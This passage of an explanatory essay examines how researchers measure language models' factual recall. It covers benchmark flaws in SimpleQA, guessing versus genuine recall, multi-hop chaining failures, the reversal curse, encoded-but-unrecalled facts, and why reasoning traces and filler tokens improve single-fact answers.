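A model can also lose marks for a fact it has stored correctly if the question is faulty. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, examined the disagreements by hand, and estimated that about 3 per cent of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, such as a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. For others, sources disagreed on the answer, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. One asked when an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but it showed the car in both 2014 and 2015.

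Haas and colleagues removed a larger share. After thinning out duplicates and balancing the set, they had 1,218 questions and dropped 145 of them (12 per cent) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. One likely reason the share was higher is that they preferred questions that three models had all got wrong. A question with a wrong answer in the key looks very hard, so this preference also selects for such errors.

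Numbers cause a similar problem. The correct answer to a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 as wrong. Haas and colleagues gave such questions an acceptable range, here 8,199 to 8,365. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4.

Questions about facts that change over time would penalise models whose training data ended earlier. SimpleQA avoids this by specifying the time in the question, for example by asking who Meredith's partner is in season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*. *The FACTS Leaderboard* follows the same rule and gives "Who was the US president in 1995?" as an example. It also requires Wikipedia to support every answer, so the model probably saw the fact in training.

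A model might also have been trained on the test itself, as Epoch AI suspects of Qwen3-Max-Instruct. It would still be answering from its weights, but its score would reveal little about how well it recalls facts outside the benchmark.

### One question, one wording

SimpleQA includes only one wording of each question, but a model's ability to recall a stored fact can depend on the wording. For example, the model that Liang and colleagues trained on a single question template could not recall the codes it had learned when they used any other template.

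One SimpleQA question asks for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988. Haas and colleagues report a response saying it was impossible to find a player of that name born in that year. The benchmark gives this response the same mark whether the model stored nothing about him or learned about him from text that used his full name, Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo, rather than the shorter name in the question.

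Templates help with part of this problem. If every question about a birthplace uses the same words, the phrasing can't explain a difference between two people's results. However, a clumsy template will lower the score for its whole relation.

### Hidden hops

Some questions seem to ask for one fact but can require several. SimpleQA Verified asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model could subtract his birth year, 1817, from hers, 1847, or it could have stored the age gap itself.

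A wrong answer sometimes shows how the model reached it. Another question asks how long Prafullachandra Natwarlal Bhagwati served as Chief Justice of India, in years and days. The reference answer is 1 year and 161 days. One model gave the dates on which he took and left office, then concluded that he had served 1 year and 162 days. The original grader marked this wrong because it was a day out. The model had apparently recalled the two dates and calculated the difference.

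Other questions describe their answer. One asks which famous drummer opened a Wahoo's Fish Taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. The answer is Travis Barker, but the question doesn't name him, so the model can't start by looking up facts about him. It has to reach him from the restaurant or a list of famous drummers.

Haas and colleagues used a language model to label such cases. It classed 7.3 per cent of the questions as multi-step and 3.7 per cent, including the one about Barker, as requiring reasoning. If the labels are right, hidden hops affect at most 11 per cent of the benchmark. They are therefore a minor problem for the overall score, though they could matter when two models are only a few points apart.

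### Right answers from guesses

The most direct problem with testing a model's memory is that it can guess the right answer. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may be guessing from her Swedish-sounding name. Models also associate certain answers with certain wordings. Some, for example, tend to predict "London" after "was born in", whoever the subject is.

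How much guessing matters depends on the type of answer. A country is easy to guess from a person's name, so guessing helps much more on questions about birthplace or citizenship than on questions about full dates. Even a fifty-year range contains more than 18,000 possible days. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and its questions often ask for the day, month and year.

Earlier research on how models retrieve facts also treated some guesses as recall. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 CounterFact statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and that other researchers had used to study recall. Of these, 510 contained cues that the model could have used to guess the answer. In 365, the subject was so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

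To separate these cases, they sorted completions into four groups:

- **Generic language modelling** covers text where the next word isn't a fact, taken from Wikipedia sentences.
- **Guesswork** covers answers of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that the model doesn't give consistently. An answer counted as consistent if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases.
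- **Heuristics recall** covers consistent answers about invented people, where the researchers could identify a cue in the name or the wording. The model can't have stored these facts because the people don't exist.
- **Exact fact recall** covers answers that are correct and consistent, show none of the known cues, and concern subjects with enough Wikipedia page views that the model has probably memorised the fact.

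The requirement for consistency has some independent support. Wei and colleagues asked several models each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that the more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. But a consistent answer can still be a guess from a name. A model that takes Kye Ji-Su for a South Korean citizen because of the name could do so in every paraphrase, so Saynova and colleagues needed the invented people and the separate checks for cues.

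### What guessing does to interpretability results

Saynova and colleagues repeated two of the main experiments on fact retrieval for each group separately, using GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. One was causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used to argue that middle MLP layers look up facts at the last token of the subject.

In GPT-2 XL, only exact fact recall showed a clear peak at that position. Late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most for guesswork and generic text, and no single position was decisive for heuristics. The original conclusion therefore holds for exact fact recall, which it was meant to describe, and the evidence for it is now clearer.

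The researchers then mixed roughly equal numbers of examples from the three groups that involve facts. The average showed the familiar peak in the middle MLP layers, even though two thirds of the examples didn't show it on their own. So an average over correct answers can look like evidence of a single mechanism for retrieving facts, even when the model produced most of the answers in some other way.

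The other experiment blocked attention from the last token to earlier parts of the prompt, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues had done. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability of the answer by about 80 per cent for exact recall, 40 per cent for guesswork and 7 per cent for generic text, and made almost no difference for heuristics. In early layers, blocking attention to the words outside the subject reduced it by 15 per cent for exact recall and 50 per cent for guesswork. Geva and colleagues had measured reductions of up to 45 per cent, which suggests that the model was guessing on some of their prompts.

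These differences were large enough for a small neural network, given only the causal-tracing results, to put a completion in the right group 72 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

The contrast between the exact-recall and heuristics groups may partly reflect how models process familiar and unfamiliar names, because the subjects in the first group are well known and those in the second are invented. The heuristics group also combines guesses based on the name, which must use the subject's tokens, with guesses based on the wording, which don't have to. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some cues and that their results change with the probability the model assigns to its answer.

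### Chaining remembered facts

Comparison with questions that need two facts seems to strengthen the case for single-hop questions. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to chain facts they demonstrably know. The models were tested with reasoning turned off, so they had to answer without first writing out any steps.

They built their questions from 30 Wikidata relations between popular entities. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" chains two facts together, and the longest chains had six. They discarded chains with shortcuts, such as a direct Wikidata link between entities that should be two steps apart. For the memory test, they first asked the model about each fact separately and kept only the chains where it got every fact right. For the prompt test, they stated the facts in the prompt with invented names so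 the model couldn't use its memory. They also added 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

Three open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions when the facts were in the prompt. From memory, they correctly answered only 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions and at most 12 per cent of four-hop questions.

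The models had just answered a question about each fact, so these failures must come from difficulty in using the result of one lookup to start another. A program with a table of facts could do this easily, by using the value it found as the next key. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If it identifies Steven Spielberg only in a late layer, the layers that could have looked up his birth year have already run. Facts in the prompt are easier to chain, perhaps because attention can search the prompt in every layer.

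The drop in scores on questions with more hops fits this explanation. If each added hop succeeded as often as the first added one, a model that scored 64 per cent on two-hop questions would score about 26 per cent on four-hop questions (0.64³). The actual scores were less than half of that, so later hops seem to be harder than earlier ones, as we would expect if the model were running out of layers. However, Detkov and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals, so this is an inference from the scores.

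Putting facts in the prompt doesn't fully remove the limit. On six-hop questions, the three models scored 4 to 29 per cent when the prompt used invented names and 36 to 71 per cent when it used the real ones. Memory may have helped them with the real names, but real names may also be easier to follow. In a separate test, the researchers listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Twelve other models showed the same pattern.

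Researchers have known for several years that models can know two facts but fail to combine them. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023. In the same year, Zhong and colleagues found that edited models could recall a newly added fact but fail to combine it with others. The 2026 results show that the gap is still wide in newer, larger models when they answer without reasoning.

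This supports part of the claim that single-hop questions isolate memory, because they avoid the step at which these models lose between a third and two thirds of their two-hop answers. But a model could pass the single-fact check in *ImplicitHop* with a lucky guess, as on any benchmark, and some of its two-hop successes may be guesses too. Reasoning can also improve answers to single-hop questions, so removing the second hop doesn't necessarily remove the effect of reasoning.

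## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Single-hop questions don't require a model to chain facts, but a wrong answer still doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the weights or the model failed to recall it from that wording. Researchers have to ask about the same fact in several ways to tell these cases apart.

### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile, which has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

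Two of the ten questions test encoding, meaning whether the model has stored the fact at all. In both, the model receives the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. In one, it continues the text, which here breaks off after "along with bassist". In the other, it answers a question about the missing name. Both imitate the setting in which the model probably encountered the fact during training.

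Four more questions test knowledge without showing the article. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask for Paterson's name, and two reverse questions give his name and ask for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

The model answers each question eight times, and another model marks the answers. The model passes a question if more than half of its clearly right or wrong answers are right. The two definitions then combine these passes differently:

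- A model **encodes** a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions.
- A model **knows** a fact if it passes all four knowledge questions.

The researchers always test encoding without a reasoning trace, because a model could otherwise work out a fact it hadn't stored. They test knowledge both with and without a reasoning trace. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles. The table shows the results for four of the 13 models.

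| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

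Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but could not recall 26 per cent of all the facts, and GPT-5 had encoded but could not recall 34 per cent. Reasoning recovered more than half of these. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly nine in ten of the facts it failed to recall even with reasoning.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

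Reverse questions were also harder for almost every model. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. In multiple choice, however, nine models did better on reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both kinds.

### How the definitions affect the gap

In an August 2026 summary of this work, Calderon and colleagues argue that future accuracy gains may come less from larger models or more data than from better use of what models already store. This conclusion depends on how they measured encoding and knowledge.

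The test facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably prioritise in training data, so models are more likely to have encoded them. The figures of 95 and 98 per cent therefore don't measure how much these models have stored from obscure reports or local newspapers. Calderon and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend beyond Wikipedia.

The text before the answer may also help a model guess. A model that knows a lot about Scottish musicians might infer Paterson from the names of his bandmates without having stored this fact. The researchers tried to choose answers that a model couldn't guess, and Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts despite seeing the same text. But larger models are better at guessing. Testing models on articles about events after their training ended would show how often the text alone is enough to produce the answer.

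The largest problem is that a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one encoding question, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of passing any question of either type about a popular fact, and an 89 per cent chance for a rare one. If the results are independent, 99.8 per cent of popular facts and 98.8 per cent of rare ones will count as encoded, but only 81 and 63 per cent as known. The definitions alone would then produce a large gap between encoding and knowledge, and make rare facts look almost as well stored as popular ones but much harder to recall. In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, which makes this effect smaller, but it probably explains part of the gap.

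Direct questions give a fairer comparison because they have the same answers as the encoding questions. GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for about 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded, compared with 35 per cent when reverse questions count too.

The evidence that larger models recall facts better is also more mixed than the summary suggests. Between the 1B and 27B Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85 to 23 per cent, while the share that it had encoded but couldn't recall without reasoning rose from about 14 to 40 per cent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making these models larger doesn't necessarily improve recall. But a fact counts as a recall failure only if the model has encoded it, and the 27B model had encoded far more facts. It directly recalled 47 per cent of the facts it had encoded, compared with 6 per cent for the 1B model.

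Calderon and colleagues ran several checks of their own:

- They varied the pass mark. Even when a model had to get more than 99 per cent of its answers right, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.
- They tried three ways of treating partly correct answers, with almost no effect on the results.
- They had a second model mark 4,160 responses, and it agreed with the first on 98.2 per cent.
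- They included facts that the models hadn't encoded, and separately compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. Reverse questions remained harder in both cases.
- They reviewed 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 of them as faulty.

These checks make it unlikely that marking errors or the choice of pass mark explains the results. They don't address the difference between "at least one" and "all four".

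### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, named the difficulty with reverse questions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time when the training text gave the description first, but never when it gave the name first. In the second case, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data, and training on 30 rewordings of each fact didn't help. Models could answer reverse questions when the statement was in the prompt.

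The researchers found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a parent (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) for 79 per cent of the celebrities they asked about. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

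A nearest-neighbour memory would produce this failure. If "Tom Cruise, mother" is a key and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is its value, a question about Pfeiffer's son matches no key. The outer-product memory W still contains the fact. Multiplying W by the key returns the value, but getting the key from the value would require multiplying by the transpose of W, which is W with its rows and columns swapped. A transformer never does this because it always multiplies by its stored matrices in the same direction.

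Calderon and colleagues argue from their multiple-choice results that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse. However, the options may give the model the name it needs to look up the fact. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk and Oasis is an option, the model can look up where Oasis first played. It could therefore choose correctly even if it had stored the fact in only one direction.

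Changing the training can reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their normal order. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing power.

A model that gets better at answering reverse questions hasn't necessarily stored one fact it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on sentences with some words blanked out, each followed by the full sentence. The model then correctly answered 45 per cent of reverse questions about invented celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary training. Accuracy fell to zero when they never blanked out the name that the reverse question would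 ask for.

The vectors inside the model's MLP layers when it answered a question were far from those when it answered the reverse question. Given the difference between two vectors, a simple classifier also couldn't tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. This suggests that the training had added a second entry for the reverse question. But the distances were measured on only 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the two entries may still be connected in a more complicated way.

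### Answers that a model never gives

Even when a question runs in the usual direction, a model may fail to produce an answer that it can recognise. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this by scoring many possible answers to each question. They measured knowledge as the share of correct-wrong answer pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

They calculated this measure with two kinds of score. External scores use the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state after the question and a proposed answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than any external score.

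In one study, researchers tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. A score computed from the models' internal states measured 40 per cent more knowledge on average than the best score computed from their outputs. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

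The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second. We would expect this if the name B58 had moved the query towards a stored fact about BMW, although the researchers didn't measure distances between stored facts.

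For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. When Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong and the correct answer had a probability below 1 per cent, 7.2 per cent of the questions still qualified. Sampling more answers is therefore of limited use. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, but accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

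These results show that the model can recognise an answer, which is easier than recalling it. The probe receives the answer along with the question, much as a model does in multiple choice. The added answer was also the only candidate that the model hadn't written itself, so the probe might have responded to some other difference between it and the rest.

A much smaller hint can be enough for a model to produce the answer itself. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected 40 to 50 per cent of the errors in 13 of the models and a smaller share in the three weakest. Giving the models a random token instead lowered accuracy.

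A first token also helps a model guess. If someone asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and says that the answer starts with "P", a person might say "Paris" without knowing the fact. To separate this effect from memory, Sok and colleagues selected questions for which the model had not given the correct first token a high probability. They then compared the correct token with an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and had a similar probability. In the Olympics example, this might be "L" for London.

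Four models continued the correct start more confidently than a wrong one in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance. The models therefore had some information about the right answer, but the preference was modest, and guessing probably accounts for some of the corrected errors. The models could seldom use this information without help. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 first characters, the correct start usually ranked below the model's original wrong one.

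### Confabulations and semantic illusions

Rewording a question gives the model no part of the answer, so it is a cleaner test of whether the model can recall a fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) divided errors into three groups by asking each question in different words, with different instructions and with different sampling settings.

If any version produced the correct answer, they called the original error a **semantic illusion**. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called the error a **confabulation**. If no version produced the correct answer but at least one answer expressed uncertainty, they classed the error as **expressed uncertainty** and didn't count it as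 a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. With ten rewordings, 62 per cent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 per cent were confabulations and 2 per cent were expressed uncertainty. They then instructed the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 per cent, while semantic illusions stayed about the same.

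The share of confabulations is only an upper limit on the facts that a model can't reach, because another wording might still succeed. The share of semantic illusions can overstate the facts it can reach, because one lucky guess is enough for an error to count as one. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing an answer will get it right at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time. In a test with 30 rewordings, Gemma answered only 17 per cent of them correctly for the typical semantic illusion, and Llama only 13 per cent.

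The distinction helps predict which errors are easy to correct. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods that use uncertainty to detect errors. Of the errors flagged, they corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions but only 4 per cent of the confabulations. The methods were given only the original questions, so they couldn't reuse a wording that had worked.

Two wordings of a question can have the same average success rate even if the model recalls different facts with each. In a nearest-neighbour memory, this would happen if rewording moved the query slightly closer to the right entry for some facts and further away for others. Rewording could therefore matter even though Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference on WikiProfile between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones, because their 104 statistical tests compared overall success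 rates.

### When the nearest fact is the wrong one

Researchers can't see which stored fact an ordinary model retrieves for a question. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (*A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, 2026) made this visible by storing the facts about each of 150 films in a separate adapter, a small set of add-on weights for Qwen3.5-2B. On new questions with a single answer, such as who directed a film, the model answered 0.7 per cent correctly on its own and 25 per cent with the film's adapter.

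They then tested whether similarity could find a useful adapter. They took questions about 30 of the films and chose among the adapters for the other 120. With the adapter whose film description was most similar to the question, the model scored 1.7 per cent, the same as with no adapter. Choosing by the distance between the adapters' weights gave the same result. With the correct film's adapter, the model scored 30 per cent.

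This experiment shows that the adapter for a similar film is no substitute for the right one. Two similar films seldom have the same director, so a lookup that picks the neighbouring film's adapter will usually return the wrong name. The experiment doesn't show that a similarity search would miss the right adapter, because the researchers deliberately left that adapter out. The search did find related films, such as ones by the same director, and when a film was available as a candidate, it was its own nearest neighbour. Pulici and colleagues also point out that matching film titles would send many questions to the right adapter.

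A small test of another system suggests that lookup errors are avoidable. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a method for storing facts from a conversation in a model's weights under purpose-built keys. With 32 facts and five models, there were 59 failures. In 44 of them the system had failed to store the right fact, and in the other 15 it found the right value but failed to generate it. None came from looking up a different fact. Ordinary training doesn't design keys for later questions, so we can't expect lookups in pretrained models to be as reliable.

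The nearest-neighbour account can therefore explain failures of recall, but only if we treat storing a fact and retrieving it as separate steps. This limits what we can infer from the distance between a query and the stored facts. Even when a query lands far from all of them, the weights may still hold an answer that a different wording would reach. If it lands close to the wrong fact, as may have happened with the Volvo B58, the lookup would appear successful.

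## Why reasoning helps with questions that need no steps

A reasoning trace is clearly useful when a question chains several facts, but the theorem about reasoning traces by Ravfogel and colleagues does not guarantee the same advantage for single-hop questions. If recall were one fixed lookup, a model would find the fact immediately or not at all, so reasoning first should add little.

Several studies have found that reasoning can help a lot with questions that need no steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues measured the gain and then ran controlled experiments to explain it.

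### Reasoning switched on and off

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, three hybrid models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Each model uses the same weights in both modes, so if it gives a fact only with reasoning on, it either had the fact stored already or guessed it. The questions were the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions sample covered the same four relations as *Inside-Out* (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), whose answers are hard to guess.

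Each model answered each question 100 times in each mode. From these answers, the researchers calculated pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is correct. When k is high, pass@k includes questions that a model can answer correctly but seldom does. An answer with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

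Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gain often grew with k. At some values of k, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k on SimpleQA Verified. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives models access to answers they could hardly ever reach without it.

Luck could explain part of this result. Calderon and colleagues point out that reasoning may make a model's answers more varied, which makes them more likely to include the right one. But variety alone shouldn't raise the average accuracy of a single answer, which also improved. On WikiProfile, models that reasoned recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with under 20 per cent of those they hadn't encoded.

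Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar gain in single answers. When they forced GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to leave its reasoning trace empty, its score on TriviaQA fell from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent. An empty trace may be unfamiliar to a model trained to reason, which could exaggerate the difference. Hybrid models are a fairer test because their developers train them to answer both with and without reasoning.

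If reasoning helped by breaking questions into steps, complex questions should benefit most. Gekhman and colleagues compared the 97 questions in SimpleQA Verified labelled as multi-step or requiring reasoning with the other 903, and found no evidence that the complex questions gained more. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain on complex questions included zero. With only 97 complex questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. But simple questions make up nine tenths of the benchmark, so breaking questions into steps can't account for most of the overall gain.

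### Filler instead of thoughts

One possible explanation is that a longer reasoning trace gives the model more computation to use, whatever words it contains. Every extra token passes through all the model's layers, and the model can attend to the resulting hidden states when it produces its answer. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer effect.

To test this, they replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent with reasoning off to 26.2 per cent with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions.

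When asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off, a year too late. With reasoning on, it answered 2018, although in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 when filler of the same length replaced the trace.

The model might perform better in reasoning mode because its training included more examples of that mode. To test this, the researchers kept reasoning on but gave the model "Let me think." only once. The long filler consistently did better than this short one, so length matters. However, the increases from 20.6 to 26.2 and from 45.7 to 55.4 are from reasoning off to filler, so they could also include some benefit from the mode itself.

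On SimpleQA Verified, adding more filler improved performance until the input reached about 2,048 tokens. Performance then declined steadily as the input grew to 16,384 tokens.

Filler also can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, as a written fact can, because its words are the same whatever the model has found. It therefore adds room for parallel work but doesn't let the model start again from a new result. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) were able to read retrieved facts from the hidden states at filler tokens in two large open models, which supports the idea that models do useful work there.

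Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.9 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions with its own reasoning traces. These figures leave out a few questions, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, filler seems to provide at least three quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Across repeated attempts, filler never fully matched real reasoning, so the content of a trace may matter most for answers that the model seldom gives.

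### Recalling related facts first

The traces for simple questions tended to list candidate answers, describe an intended search or mention related facts, and rarely contained logical derivations. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming.

The researchers used a language model to extract the factual statements from each trace. They removed statements that only repeated the question or that linked it to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining list, either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its trace with reasoning on. Both versions did considerably better than filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, the list in place of the trace did as well as full reasoning while using far fewer tokens.

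With reasoning off, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement identifying Birendra as the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning off. It again answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler, the model answered Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

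Counting through the kings is arguably a hidden step in this example. Once the list reaches Mahendra, the ninth king, the model only has to recall who succeeded him, and it may have stored that fact more firmly than each king's number. If so, the trace has replaced a hard question with an easier one.

The filter also let through statements that named the answer, Birendra, without identifying him as the tenth king. When the researchers removed every statement that mentioned the answer, the lists helped less but still did considerably better than filler. Some of the benefit therefore came from seeing the right name, much as a multiple-choice option can help a model find a fact, but related facts helped even without it.

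Factual priming is compatible with nearest-neighbour lookup if the query can change while the model writes. The two-fact memory described earlier has keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a question about the second fact produces the query (0.96, 0.28). The memory's scores for the two values are 0.96 and 0.80, so it returns the first value, which is wrong. Now suppose that writing down a related fact adds (0, 1) to the query. Rescaled to length 1, the new query is (0.6, 0.8), which matches the second key exactly. The scores become 0.6 and 1, and the memory returns the right value.

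A false fact could have the opposite effect. If it added (0, −1), the rescaled query would be (0.8, −0.6) and the scores would be 0.8 and 0, so the memory would return the wrong value by a wider margin than before. Gekhman and colleagues didn't measure the model's hidden states, so we don't know whether real queries move like this.

### When the related facts are false

The related facts a model generates come from the same weights as its answers, so some of these facts will be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces using a separate call to the same model with web search. They excluded traces that contained no facts or contained facts that the search could neither confirm nor refute.

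On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 per cent of the traces whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. The difference was larger on EntityQuestions, where the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces with and without false facts within each question, using only questions with at least ten traces of each kind. They plotted each question's accuracy with false facts against its accuracy without them, then fitted a line through the points. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the line passes close to the origin, a question that the model gets right 50 per cent of the time without false facts is one it would get right about 42 per cent of the time with them. This gap is much smaller than the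 one in the overall figures.

Even the smaller gap may be an overestimate. An accuracy rate based on as few as ten traces is noisy, and noise in the clean-trace rates would push the slope below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The comparison is also correlational. A trace that starts badly might produce both a false fact and a wrong answer without the false fact causing the wrong answer.

The researchers also simulated a model that used only traces whose facts were all correct. Accuracy rose from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. A system that could check every fact by searching the web could usually search for the answer too, so Gekhman and colleagues suggest using such checks during training instead, to reward traces that contain correct facts.

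Reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happened on TriviaQA, and how often reasoning corrected a wrong answer, in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. The table gives their results as shares of all questions, for five sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Wrong without reasoning, right with it | Right without reasoning, wrong with it | Net gain (percentage points) |
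|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 |
| 4 billion | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 |
| 14 billion | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 |

With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model failed to answer correctly about one in seven of the questions it had got right without reasoning. In such cases, the reasoning traces often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". If the models sampled their outputs, as they usually do, two runs in the same mode would also disagree on some questions, so reasoning may not have caused all of these changes.

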